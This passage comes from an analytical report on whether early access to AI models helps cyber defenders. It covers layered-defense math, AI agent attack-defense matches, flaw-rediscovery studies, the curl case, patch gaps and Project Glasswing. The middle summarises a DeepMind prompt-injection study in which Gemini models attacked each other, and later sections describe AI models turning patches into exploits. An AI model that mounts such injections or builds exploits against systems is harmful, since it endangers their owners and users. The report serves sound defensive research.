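When P is small, this is roughly N × p^n. Each extra layer multiplies the risk by p, while each extra attack adds only p^n. In Lohn's example, ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time have a one in a thousand chance of being breached by five attacks. About sixteen more layers of the same quality would keep the risk at that level against five million attacks.

Lohn's formula can be combined with the contest function to compare newer and older models, which Lohn did not do. The combination assumes that an attacker has to win a separate contest at each layer. With m = 1, the attacker gets past a layer 50% of the time against an equal defender and 26% of the time against one with a six-month lead. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through every layer.

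| Layers | Equal models | Defender has a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 3 | 74% | 16% |
| 5 | 27% | 1.2% |

The same lead in AI barely helps a defender with one layer of defense but helps a lot with five. An organization that wants to benefit from better models therefore needs several defenses that those models can strengthen.

The layers have to be independent for this to work, and a stolen administrator's password may open several at once. Some systems also have few layers. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information from websites. These sites were built to give users direct access to their own data, so there was little else in the way. Automated attacks, such as worms, usually repeat the same technique, so today their attempts tend to all succeed or all fail against a given target. Lohn studied independent attacks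 because AI might make each attempt different.

Layers can also work by slowing attackers down until defenders catch them. In Lohn's version of this strategy, success depends on how quickly defenders detect intruders compared with how quickly intruders get through a layer. If AI speeds up both equally, each attack is no more likely to succeed, but attackers can launch more of them in the same time. A lead that makes detection faster relative to attack lowers the risk at every layer.

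Lohn's most demanding case is an attacker who learns. Once he beats a defense, it stays beaten until someone catches him and repairs the damage. If each defense stops 95% of attempts, he fails an average of 19 times before getting past one, or 285 times before getting past 15. Each failure is a chance to catch him. Lohn calculates that if defenders notice 5% of attempts, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through unnoticed is below 5%. Doubling the number of defenses or the detection rate would cut that chance to around one in a hundred million.

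The effect is just as large in the other direction. By the same formula, if a stealthier model let attackers cut the detection rate from 5% to 4%, the chance of a breach would rise to about 59%. At 2.5%, a breach would be almost certain. Layered defenses work well against more attackers of the same skill, but a small improvement in skill can defeat them. Defenders who rely on detection would have to keep improving it at least as fast as attackers learn to avoid it.

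Lohn's model leaves out some effects that would help attackers and some that would help defenders. Its learning attackers do not share what they discover, so it overestimates defenders' chances. But repairs made after one attack do not stop other attackers in the model, though in practice they often would. Lohn offers the formulas as a way to build intuition about scale, and they can't establish whether real defenses are independent or how often they fail.

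### What happens when AI agents attack and defend

Experiments can test some of these assumptions. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. Each team had one agent defending a Linux machine with built-in flaws and another attacking the other team's identical machine. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrative access to its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only the other machine's network address.

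With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at each role. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of their attempts, while attackers gained at least some access in 28.3% of theirs, a statistically significant difference. But defenders often broke their own services, for example by changing settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. They fixed a flaw and kept everything running in only 23.9% of attempts, and did so while also keeping the attacker out completely in only 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

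This is weak evidence that attack and defense are equally hard. With only 46 attempts per role, the 95% interval for the strictest comparison runs from a 4-point advantage for defense to a 30-point advantage for attack. Breaking in and fixing a flaw are also different tasks, so a higher success rate at one doesn't mean that side would win. Some attackers may have failed because they never found the flaw, not because anyone had fixed it. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes is very short for an attack with several stages. Several members of the team work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

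The same model played both roles, so the matches don't measure the value of a lead. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes similar matches between different models, in which a model called alias1 faced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most ended in ties. Each team attacked and defended at the same time, so the overall results don't isolate the effect of having a stronger defender.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), comes closer to testing the argument in Toner's footnote. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The team set several Gemini models against each other in 100 artificial scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted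 all of the attacker's first 150 attempts.

| Defending model | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon, the newest and strongest model, resisted every attack by the three older models, but not every attack when it was also the attacker. It resisted attacks by leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in at least 96% of scenarios. These results are consistent with a standing advantage for defenders.

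But a newer model was not always safer against an older attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash defended about as well against itself as against 3.6 Flash, whose attacks still succeeded in almost a quarter of the scenarios. General ability did not guarantee good defense either. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do well on standard capability tests, yet neither resisted more than 9% of attacks by any Gemini model. The contest function gives equal opponents equal odds, but when a Gemini model faced itself, the defender held out in 17% to 87% of scenarios. Some of the difference between models must come from how well their developers prepared them for this kind of attack.

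More attempts helped the attacker, as expected from the simple arithmetic. When Argon attacked itself with up to 320 attempts, its resistance fell from 87% to 66%. Kurakin and colleagues did not report how the older Gemini attackers would have done against Argon with that many attempts.

The experiment covers only one kind of attack. The attacker's goals in the scenarios were harmless actions, and the team switched off the Gemini models' external safeguards. Flash models belong to Google's smaller and cheaper line, so they differ from Argon in more than age. The defending model was also the target itself, rather than a guard for someone's network. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test the full claim by giving the defenders of a realistic computer network a newer model than the attackers have.

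### When coverage matters more than the model

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used simulated networks to test the reverse situation, in which the defender has a weaker model than the attacker. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organization can run on its own computers. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured nothing on these networks.

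On a six-machine network with no defender, the attacker captured all six targets. When an agent defended only one machine, the attacker went around that machine and captured four. When agents defended all six, it captured none. These numbers were the same whichever model was defending. On a 30-machine network, defending one machine made little difference, but defending every machine cut the number of targets captured from 20 to zero with either model.

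The defense of the larger network was only partly a success, because the defenders had blocked all traffic and made every server unreachable. A real company could not protect its website that way. Even so, protecting every machine mattered much more than having the better model. The work was mostly standard security measures that both models could carry out, so a stronger model added little.

The better model did matter on a more realistic company network. When Opus 4.6 was defending, the attacker gained control of 45% fewer machines than with no defense and progressed about three times more slowly. When alias2-mini was defending, the attacker gained control of 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defense. Alias2-mini noticed the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out of the system. Defenders started 30 minutes early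 and knew the whole network, but these advantages did not make up for alias2-mini's poor decisions.

Defenders need to do more than cover every machine in one company, because many attackers don't mind which company they hit. In his survey of the cyber offense-defense balance, Lohn notes that criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can pick the hospital or school with the worst defenses. If 990 hospitals out of 1,000 use the newest models, these criminals can concentrate on the other ten. The average strength of hospital security would then be a poor guide to how many attacks succeed.

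AI could also make the weakest targets stronger. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations could set up their systems as securely as the best-defended large companies. They might even become harder to attack than those companies, since they have fewer systems to protect.

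## Can defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers catch up?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers did not intend, such as reveal another user's data. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the developers do not, so called because the developers have had zero days to fix it.

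Defenders who get a new model first can search their own software with it and fix what it finds. If they do this well, attackers who get a similar model six months later may find nothing to exploit. Whether this works depends on how many flaws there are, whether different searches find the same ones, and how quickly people install patches.

### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

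Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance between offense and defense can change as both sides invest more. Earlier writers often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, he should need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Their simplest example of a changing ratio is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because invaders go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the benefit.

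They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N,

as long as neither side finds more than N. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero-days for the attacker |
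|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When each side finds ten flaws, nine of the attacker's ten still work, because the defender has fixed only a tenth of the total. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 zero-days. After that point, the defender has fixed so many flaws that further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

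Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws only while both sides find a small share of them, and this stops being true when both sides find most of them.

The later, defensive phase arrives only if defenders can cover every point of attack and each covered point is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions. Interceptors sometimes miss, and if a ship launched enough of them to block every path, they would collide with one another. More missiles on both sides would therefore keep helping the attacker.

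In the model, a better tool for finding flaws has the same effect as more effort, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searching to favor attackers at first and defenders eventually. They also thought defenders might benefit sooner, because attackers and defenders using automated tools might find more of the same flaws than human searchers do. Attackers would then have fewer flaws that defenders had not also found.

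Their table assumes equal effort, but the formula can also show how much a lead helps. In the earlier contest example, a six-month lead made the defender 2.8 times as strong as the attacker. If that means 2.8 times as many finds, the attacker's best possible result falls from 25 zero-days to about nine. Once the attacker can find 36 flaws, he has no zero-days left, because the defender has found all 100 flaws by then. So a lead makes the dangerous phase milder and shorter but doesn't remove it.

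The formula assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't alter the basic pattern. The changes can still affect how long the dangerous phase lasts, and with enough new code the defensive phase might never come.

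### Few flaws or many?

Two simple models of software flaws lead to opposite advice for defenders. In the few-flaws model, a program has a limited number of flaws, and a stronger AI finds nearly everything that a weaker one can. If defenders search thoroughly with a new frontier AI and fix the flaws they find, attackers who later get an equally good AI will find few left. The lag then gives defenders a one-time window to find and fix these flaws before attackers catch up.

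In the many-flaws model, software has too many flaws for any search to find them all, or different AI models find different ones, so each search removes only a sample. Attackers can then find new flaws even with an older AI model, and defenders have to keep searching for as long as they use the software.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender finds and fixes 60, and the attacker's model can find 20. The number of flaws the attacker can exploit depends on how many of those 20 the defender has fixed.

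| How the two searches relate | Attacker's 20 that the defender has fixed | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's model finds everything the attacker's can | 20 | 0 |
| Nearly the same finds | 18 | 2 |
| Unrelated finds | 12 | 8 |
| Mostly different finds | 5 | 15 |
| Completely different finds | 0 | 20 |

The defender's search is equally productive in every row. Even the 90% overlap in the second row leaves two flaws.

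The total number of flaws matters too. If the program had 10,000 flaws and the two searches were unrelated, fixing 60 would leave the attacker with almost all of his 20. After ten such searches, with 600 flaws fixed, he would still have about 19.

The overlap between two searches also helps estimate how many flaws exist. Ecologists estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Similarly, if two searches find 60 and 20 flaws, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 20 / 12 = 100. With only one in common, the estimate would be 1,200. A small overlap therefore suggests that many flaws exist, unless the two searches targeted different kinds of flaw.

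### How often people found the same flaw before AI

Two research teams tried to measure this overlap in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US think tank, studied zero-day exploits collected by a company they called BUSBY and checked how many of the flaws had since become public. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stock after 90 days and 5.7% after a year. Over 14 years, the longest period in the data, they had found 40%.

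The average exploit worked for 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern that explained the difference. Flaws did not disappear sooner when they were severe or when they were in popular programs.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records instead of a private stock of flaws to examine more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

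Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *What You See Is What You Get* that their first version overstated the Chrome rate. Google's testing system had automatically filed many of the duplicates in Chrome's database, and some people had reported the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier then checked the records by hand and kept only cases with two separate finders.

The two teams' results differ partly because they measured different things. RAND measured how long outsiders took to publish flaws that one company was keeping secret. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people chose to report, often for a reward, in products that many others were searching at the same time. The period also affects the results, as RAND's own figures show.

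Both methods probably undercount how often different people find the same flaw. RAND could not tell when another group had found a flaw and kept it secret, which is the case that matters most to a potential victim. Herr and colleagues missed anyone who would have found a flaw later if the developers had not already fixed it.

A critic on the hboeck blog considered RAND's data hardly trustworthy because all 207 bugs came from a single firm that RAND would not name. An exploit seller interviewed for Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* estimated that a zero-day typically lasts closer to one year than seven.

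Even so, both studies fit the many-flaws model when people do the searching. By RAND's figures, a six-month lead would have exposed between 1% and 6% of an attacker's stock of flaws. At the much higher Android rate, it would have exposed less than a quarter.

### Do AI models find the same flaws?

AI seems to have made duplicate bug reports far more common. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the new reports were correct. Every day, the list also received reports of the same bug from two different people, which he said had never happened before.

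Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained in May of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools," according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, he concluded that bugs found with AI are practically by definition not secret, and the kernel project now asks people to treat them as public. Tarreau thinks the usual secrecy before a fix is pointless if a widely available tool can find the same flaw the next day.

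Duplicate reports fit the few-flaws model, but a crowd searching the same code would also produce them even if the code has many flaws. Suppose 50 people each find five flaws at random from a pool of 1,000. Any two of them will share a flaw less than 3% of the time, yet about 28 of their 250 reports will be duplicates. The reports to Linux show that someone else will probably find an easy flaw soon, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one defender's search will catch what a particular attacker finds.

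The software security company Echo ran a more direct test. It gave three AI models the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions and checks. Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were closed, and the third, GLM-5.3, was open-weight. After Echo removed repeats and obvious errors, 121 potential issues remained. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that 100 of these appeared in only one model's results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and one appeared in all three.

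In one of the projects, the open-weight GLM-5.3 found six issues that passed Echo's automated validation and that both of the stronger, closed models missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. GLM-5.3's three searches cost about $22 in total, compared with $303 for Mythos. Mythos was the most productive model overall, with 25 validated findings to GLM-5.3's nine and GPT-5.6 Sol's eight. But a defender who relied on Mythos alone would have missed flaws that someone else could find with a cheap open-weight model.

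The ecologists' method, extended to three searches, suggests that these projects contained at least about 290 issues of the kind the models were reporting. The minimum for real vulnerabilities is probably lower. Echo tested only the findings rated High or Critical, and 42 of those 55 passed. Two models are unlikely to raise the same false alarm by chance, so false alarms reduce the overlap between searches and inflate the estimate.

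Each model also ran only once, and a model does not find the same flaws every time. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two runs by each of four models on the same code. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the confirmed flaws from the two runs appeared in both. Some of the disagreement in Echo's test is therefore ordinary variation between runs, which a second run would have reduced.

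*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) helps show which findings vary between scans. Snyk, which sells a code scanner, had AI models scan the same code five times and compared their findings with its scanner's. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's scanner had also reported, it usually found it in all five scans (134 of 158 such flaws). The models also reported 161 other issues, of which only 22 appeared in all five scans and half appeared just once.

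Almost any competent search seems to find certain flaws, while many others turn up only with luck or the right tool. *QuiLL* (2025), an evaluation of older models on known vulnerabilities, is consistent with this. Its weaker models mostly succeeded on a subset of the vulnerabilities that the stronger ones recognized, as the few-flaws model predicts. But these flaws were already public, and the models may have learned to recognize their types during training.

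Defenders can catch more of the hard-to-find flaws by repeating the search. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten inexpensive models, half of them open-weight, on real vulnerabilities that AI systems had discovered. Together the models rediscovered most of the flaws, though no single run found most of them. Repeating the search was the most consistent way to find more flaws, and it worked better when the same number of runs was spread across different models. If runs are independent, ten of them raise the chance of finding a flaw from 30% to 97%, but from 1% to only about 10%.

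The same result is useful to attackers, who can also run cheap models many times. Models that anyone can download may already be able to find a flaw that a frontier model discovers, in which case the lag gives defenders no lead on it.

Older methods also find flaws that AI misses. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and watches for failures. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared Google's fuzzer with its AI bug-finding system on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the language behind interactive web pages. In six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. The true overlap may be higher, presumably because developers often fix a flaw before the other tool reaches it. In experiments designed to correct for this, the overlap was about 60%. Either figure means an attacker with a good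 fuzzer could find flaws that an AI search had missed.

### One flaw in curl

curl is a free tool and software library that transfers data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with an estimated 30 billion installations. In May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report on a search of its code by Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, Stenberg and his colleagues agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, almost all real.

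Stenberg had expected a long list. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing," because he saw no evidence that it found more or better flaws than earlier tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities.

The other interpretation is that Mythos found little because little was left. Stenberg himself pointed out that years of fuzzing, audits and AI searches had already removed the easier flaws. A model that searches last will find less than equally good models that searched before it, so the comparison cannot show that Mythos was no better. If curl was nearly free of flaws, it would be a good example of the few-flaws model, and of defenders fixing almost all the flaws in a program.

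Later searches help test that idea. Arghire reports in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* that the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier curl release. One of them, identified by Aisle, a company with its own AI search tool, had been in the code since 2001. It involved how curl reuses an existing connection after a user's security settings have changed. The Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas it covered.

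In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By then, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to that May.

The May result was poor evidence that curl had few flaws left, because one search by one strong model had missed flaws that other people and tools found within weeks. Stenberg wrote at the time that there was more to find, and new reports arrived while he was drafting his post.

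But the later finds were mostly minor. Fourteen of the 18 flaws in the June release were low severity and the other four were medium. Stenberg says many of the newer reports describe odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. There are no public reports of anyone exploiting a curl flaw in a real attack. The many-flaws model fits curl's minor flaws well. Serious flaws may be scarce enough for the few-flaws model to apply, although attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit.

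curl is also an unusually favorable case. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing a program as a single defender, and for curl that includes security companies and volunteers around the world. A business with its own private software may have nobody else searching on its behalf. Stenberg expects any project that has not yet used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws when it does.

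### New code brings new flaws

The discussion so far has left out the new flaws that developers add whenever they change a program. The curl project, for example, accepts about 11 changes a day. Stenberg reports that when the project announces new vulnerabilities, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes elsewhere and for gaps in the fixes.

A program that keeps changing never runs out of flaws, even if defenders search well. Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month, and a search at the end of each month finds half of those in the program. The number of flaws settles at 20 before each search and 10 after it. If faster coding with AI doubles the monthly additions, both numbers double. To get back to 10 after each search, defenders would have to find two thirds of the flaws each month instead of half.

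AI-assisted coding could give defenders more software to protect. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a forecast that AI will lead to more products, and more complex ones, although it may also help people design safer software.

Programs written by AI also tend to share weaknesses. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) identifies 17 types of vulnerability in code from three models, and nine of them appeared in code from all three. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) shows that each model also tends to repeat its own characteristic flaws, even in unrelated kinds of application. For one coding model, Composer, nearly half of the flaws persisted when the researchers reworded their request.

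An attacker who recognizes which model wrote a website could use these habits to guess at flaws in the parts he cannot see, then try the same guess on thousands of sites. The regularity also helps defenders, since one automatic check could catch the flaw everywhere, and the model's developer could train later versions to avoid it. But existing sites would keep the flaw until someone fixed them.

The best time for defenders to use a lead is before they release new code. curl's maintainers already use AI tools to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says this keeps out some new bugs. In the example with 20 new flaws a month, a review that caught 80% of them before release would let four through, so the number left after each monthly search would settle at four instead of 20.

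Once code is in use, defenders have to search it again each time a better model appears, because the new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. They then have to fix those flaws before attackers get an equally good model.

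## Does early access protect real systems in time?

Early access to a new AI model protects a system only after someone has used the model to find a flaw, developers have fixed it, and the fix is running on the system. In 2026, some large software makers had fixes ready within weeks. Volunteer projects took much longer, and many organizations were slow to install fixes.

### From discovery to installation

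Most fixes go through six steps. Someone discovers a possible flaw, confirms that it is real and discloses it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers repair the code and release a new version, and then users install it.

A recent flaw in the Linux kernel shows how slow the later steps can be. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the flaw, which attackers could use over the internet without logging in (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026). Anthropic says its Claude model wrote an exploit that took full control of certain servers. The kernel's maintainers released a four-line fix in mid-October. But many companies get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and both still listed their versions as vulnerable on October 31. By early November, a security researcher had counted about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers and seen scanning that seemed to target this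 flaw.

AI has sped up bug discovery the most. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations search important software for bugs with Mythos Preview before similar models become widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners find bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Confirmation has not kept up with discovery. Models can produce evidence that a flaw is real, but Anthropic usually has outside security firms reproduce each finding, and it calls this human review the limiting step. Disclosure also depends on how many reports maintainers can handle. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company tries to agree with them on a sustainable pace before it sends a project many reports.

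AI helps with repairs, though unevenly. Stenberg says some of the fixes Anthropic suggested for curl were almost exactly right, but more often his team had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Repairs go faster when a company owns the code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used an already public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software.

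AI has helped least with installing patches. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), companies often test a patch before installing it in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime.

### The effective lead

The deployment delay, D, is the time between defenders' first access to a capability and working protection on the systems at risk. It covers all six steps. Attackers get the capability after the lag, L, and then need some time, B, to put it to use. If defenders get access at time zero, their protection is ready at D and the attacks begin at L + B. Defenders are therefore ahead by

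effective lead = L + B − D.

Suppose attackers get access to a model six months after defenders do, then need another month to build an attack. A browser that updates within a month of defenders getting access is protected at least six months before the attack is ready. A medical device that gets its update after 18 months is exposed for 11 months.

| System | D (months) | Effective lead (months) |
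|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1 | 6 |
| Company firewall | 3 | 4 |
| Medical device | 18 | −11 |

The firewall figure comes from a real case. In *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks reports that it began testing Mythos on April 7 and had patches for all its customer-run products by May 13, 36 days later. Palo Alto also says that companies take an average of 55 days to install patches (Fierce Network, *Palo Alto*). The two periods add up to 91 days, or about three months.

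Better AI may hardly change the lead if it speeds up only the early steps. If finding and repairing the flaw takes two of the medical device's 18 months, doing both instantly would still leave the device nine months behind.

Defenders can sometimes protect a system before a patch is ready. Owners of servers with the Linux flaw could turn off the affected feature or block the unusual network traffic that triggers it. Palo Alto sells a firewall feature called virtual patching, which blocks attacks on a flaw before the software's maker fixes it. Such measures can shorten D considerably, but someone still has to apply them to each system.

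### How a patch can help attackers

Once developers publish a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what flaw was fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. According to Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026), Google considers this more efficient than looking for unknown flaws, because attackers have much less material to search.

AI can quickly turn patches into working exploits. In tests Axios describes, Mythos worked from recent patches for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. It used 18 of the flaws to crash the system and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also turned 18 Firefox patches into eight working exploits. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's estimate of roughly $2,000 per exploit.

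Open-weight models can do this too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that were public in the browser's code but had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on all six releases in the study, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

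Each attack on Firefox took GLM-5.3 between 12 and 48 hours, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work. GLM-5.3 got past Firefox's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, each time by rediscovering a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in an earlier release while testing Mythos, so either that search missed this flaw or the flaw was newer.

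Criminals have automated the same process. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that Google found exposed on the internet. Its software, called exploit_agent, compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw that the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google said it had never before seen attackers do this without human involvement.

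After a patch is public, the lag hardly matters for that flaw, because attackers already have models that can exploit it. A user is then exposed from roughly the time attackers can exploit the flaw until the user installs the patch. If attackers need four days and a company takes 55 to install the patch, the company is exposed for 51 days.

The table compares some recent times. In the BeyondTrust case, from Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), an AI research agent had discovered a flaw in remote-access software. A Red Hat manager gave the estimate for Fortune 500 companies in an interview for TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). The government deadline, reported by Hackaday, was for a flaw in OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers.

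| Attack or defense | Time |
|---|---|
| Mythos turns a Windows patch into an exploit | up to about 6 hours |
| GLM-5.3 turns Firefox fixes into an exploit | 12 to 48 hours |
| Attackers exploit the BeyondTrust flaw | within 4 days of disclosure |
| US federal agencies must install the OpenSSH patch | 3 days |
| Open-source maintainers repair a serious flaw found by Mythos | 2 weeks on average |
| Fortune 500 companies patch a critical flaw | over 40 days on average |
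| Companies in general install a patch | 55 days on average |

These figures are a rough guide. The attack times come from fast or notable cases, and the two averages for companies come from vendors that sell help with patching. The two-week average for open-source repairs dates from May and presumably leaves out flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed. Including those flaws would raise the average.

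Most flaws never lead to a known attack. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Missing a patch therefore doesn't always endanger a company that patches slowly, but the company can't always tell which patches matter before the attacks start.

The software industry usually keeps the details of a flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. This gives users time to update. Secrecy works less well for open-source software, because anyone can read the fix. Even where the details stay secret, 45 days may be too short, since the average company reportedly needs about 55 days to update.

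Holding back patches would leave everyone vulnerable, and someone else may soon find the same flaw, as the OpenSSH team has seen happen with bugs found using AI. The team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, which shortens the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

### What the early-access programs fixed in 2026

Project Glasswing has the most detailed public record. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's early figures for open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

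| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had sent 3,225 other findings straight to maintainers without this check. It had also confirmed many flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report.

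Based on the earlier figures of a six-month lag and a one-month delay for attackers, defenders had until November 7 to deal with the flaws Mythos could find. By November 2, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no new ones arrived. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic sent many of the reports only in the autumn, Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and some of the flaws may not be worth fixing.

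Anthropic's ledger of individual findings lists far fewer flaws fixed by maintainers than its dashboard reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 entries marked as fixed in September, when the dashboard gave 421. By November the ledger had 217 and the dashboard 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Delays in updating the ledger may explain part of the gap. Until someone checks the individual fixes, 217 is the more cautious figure.

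Anthropic also seems to have overstated how serious the flaws were. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

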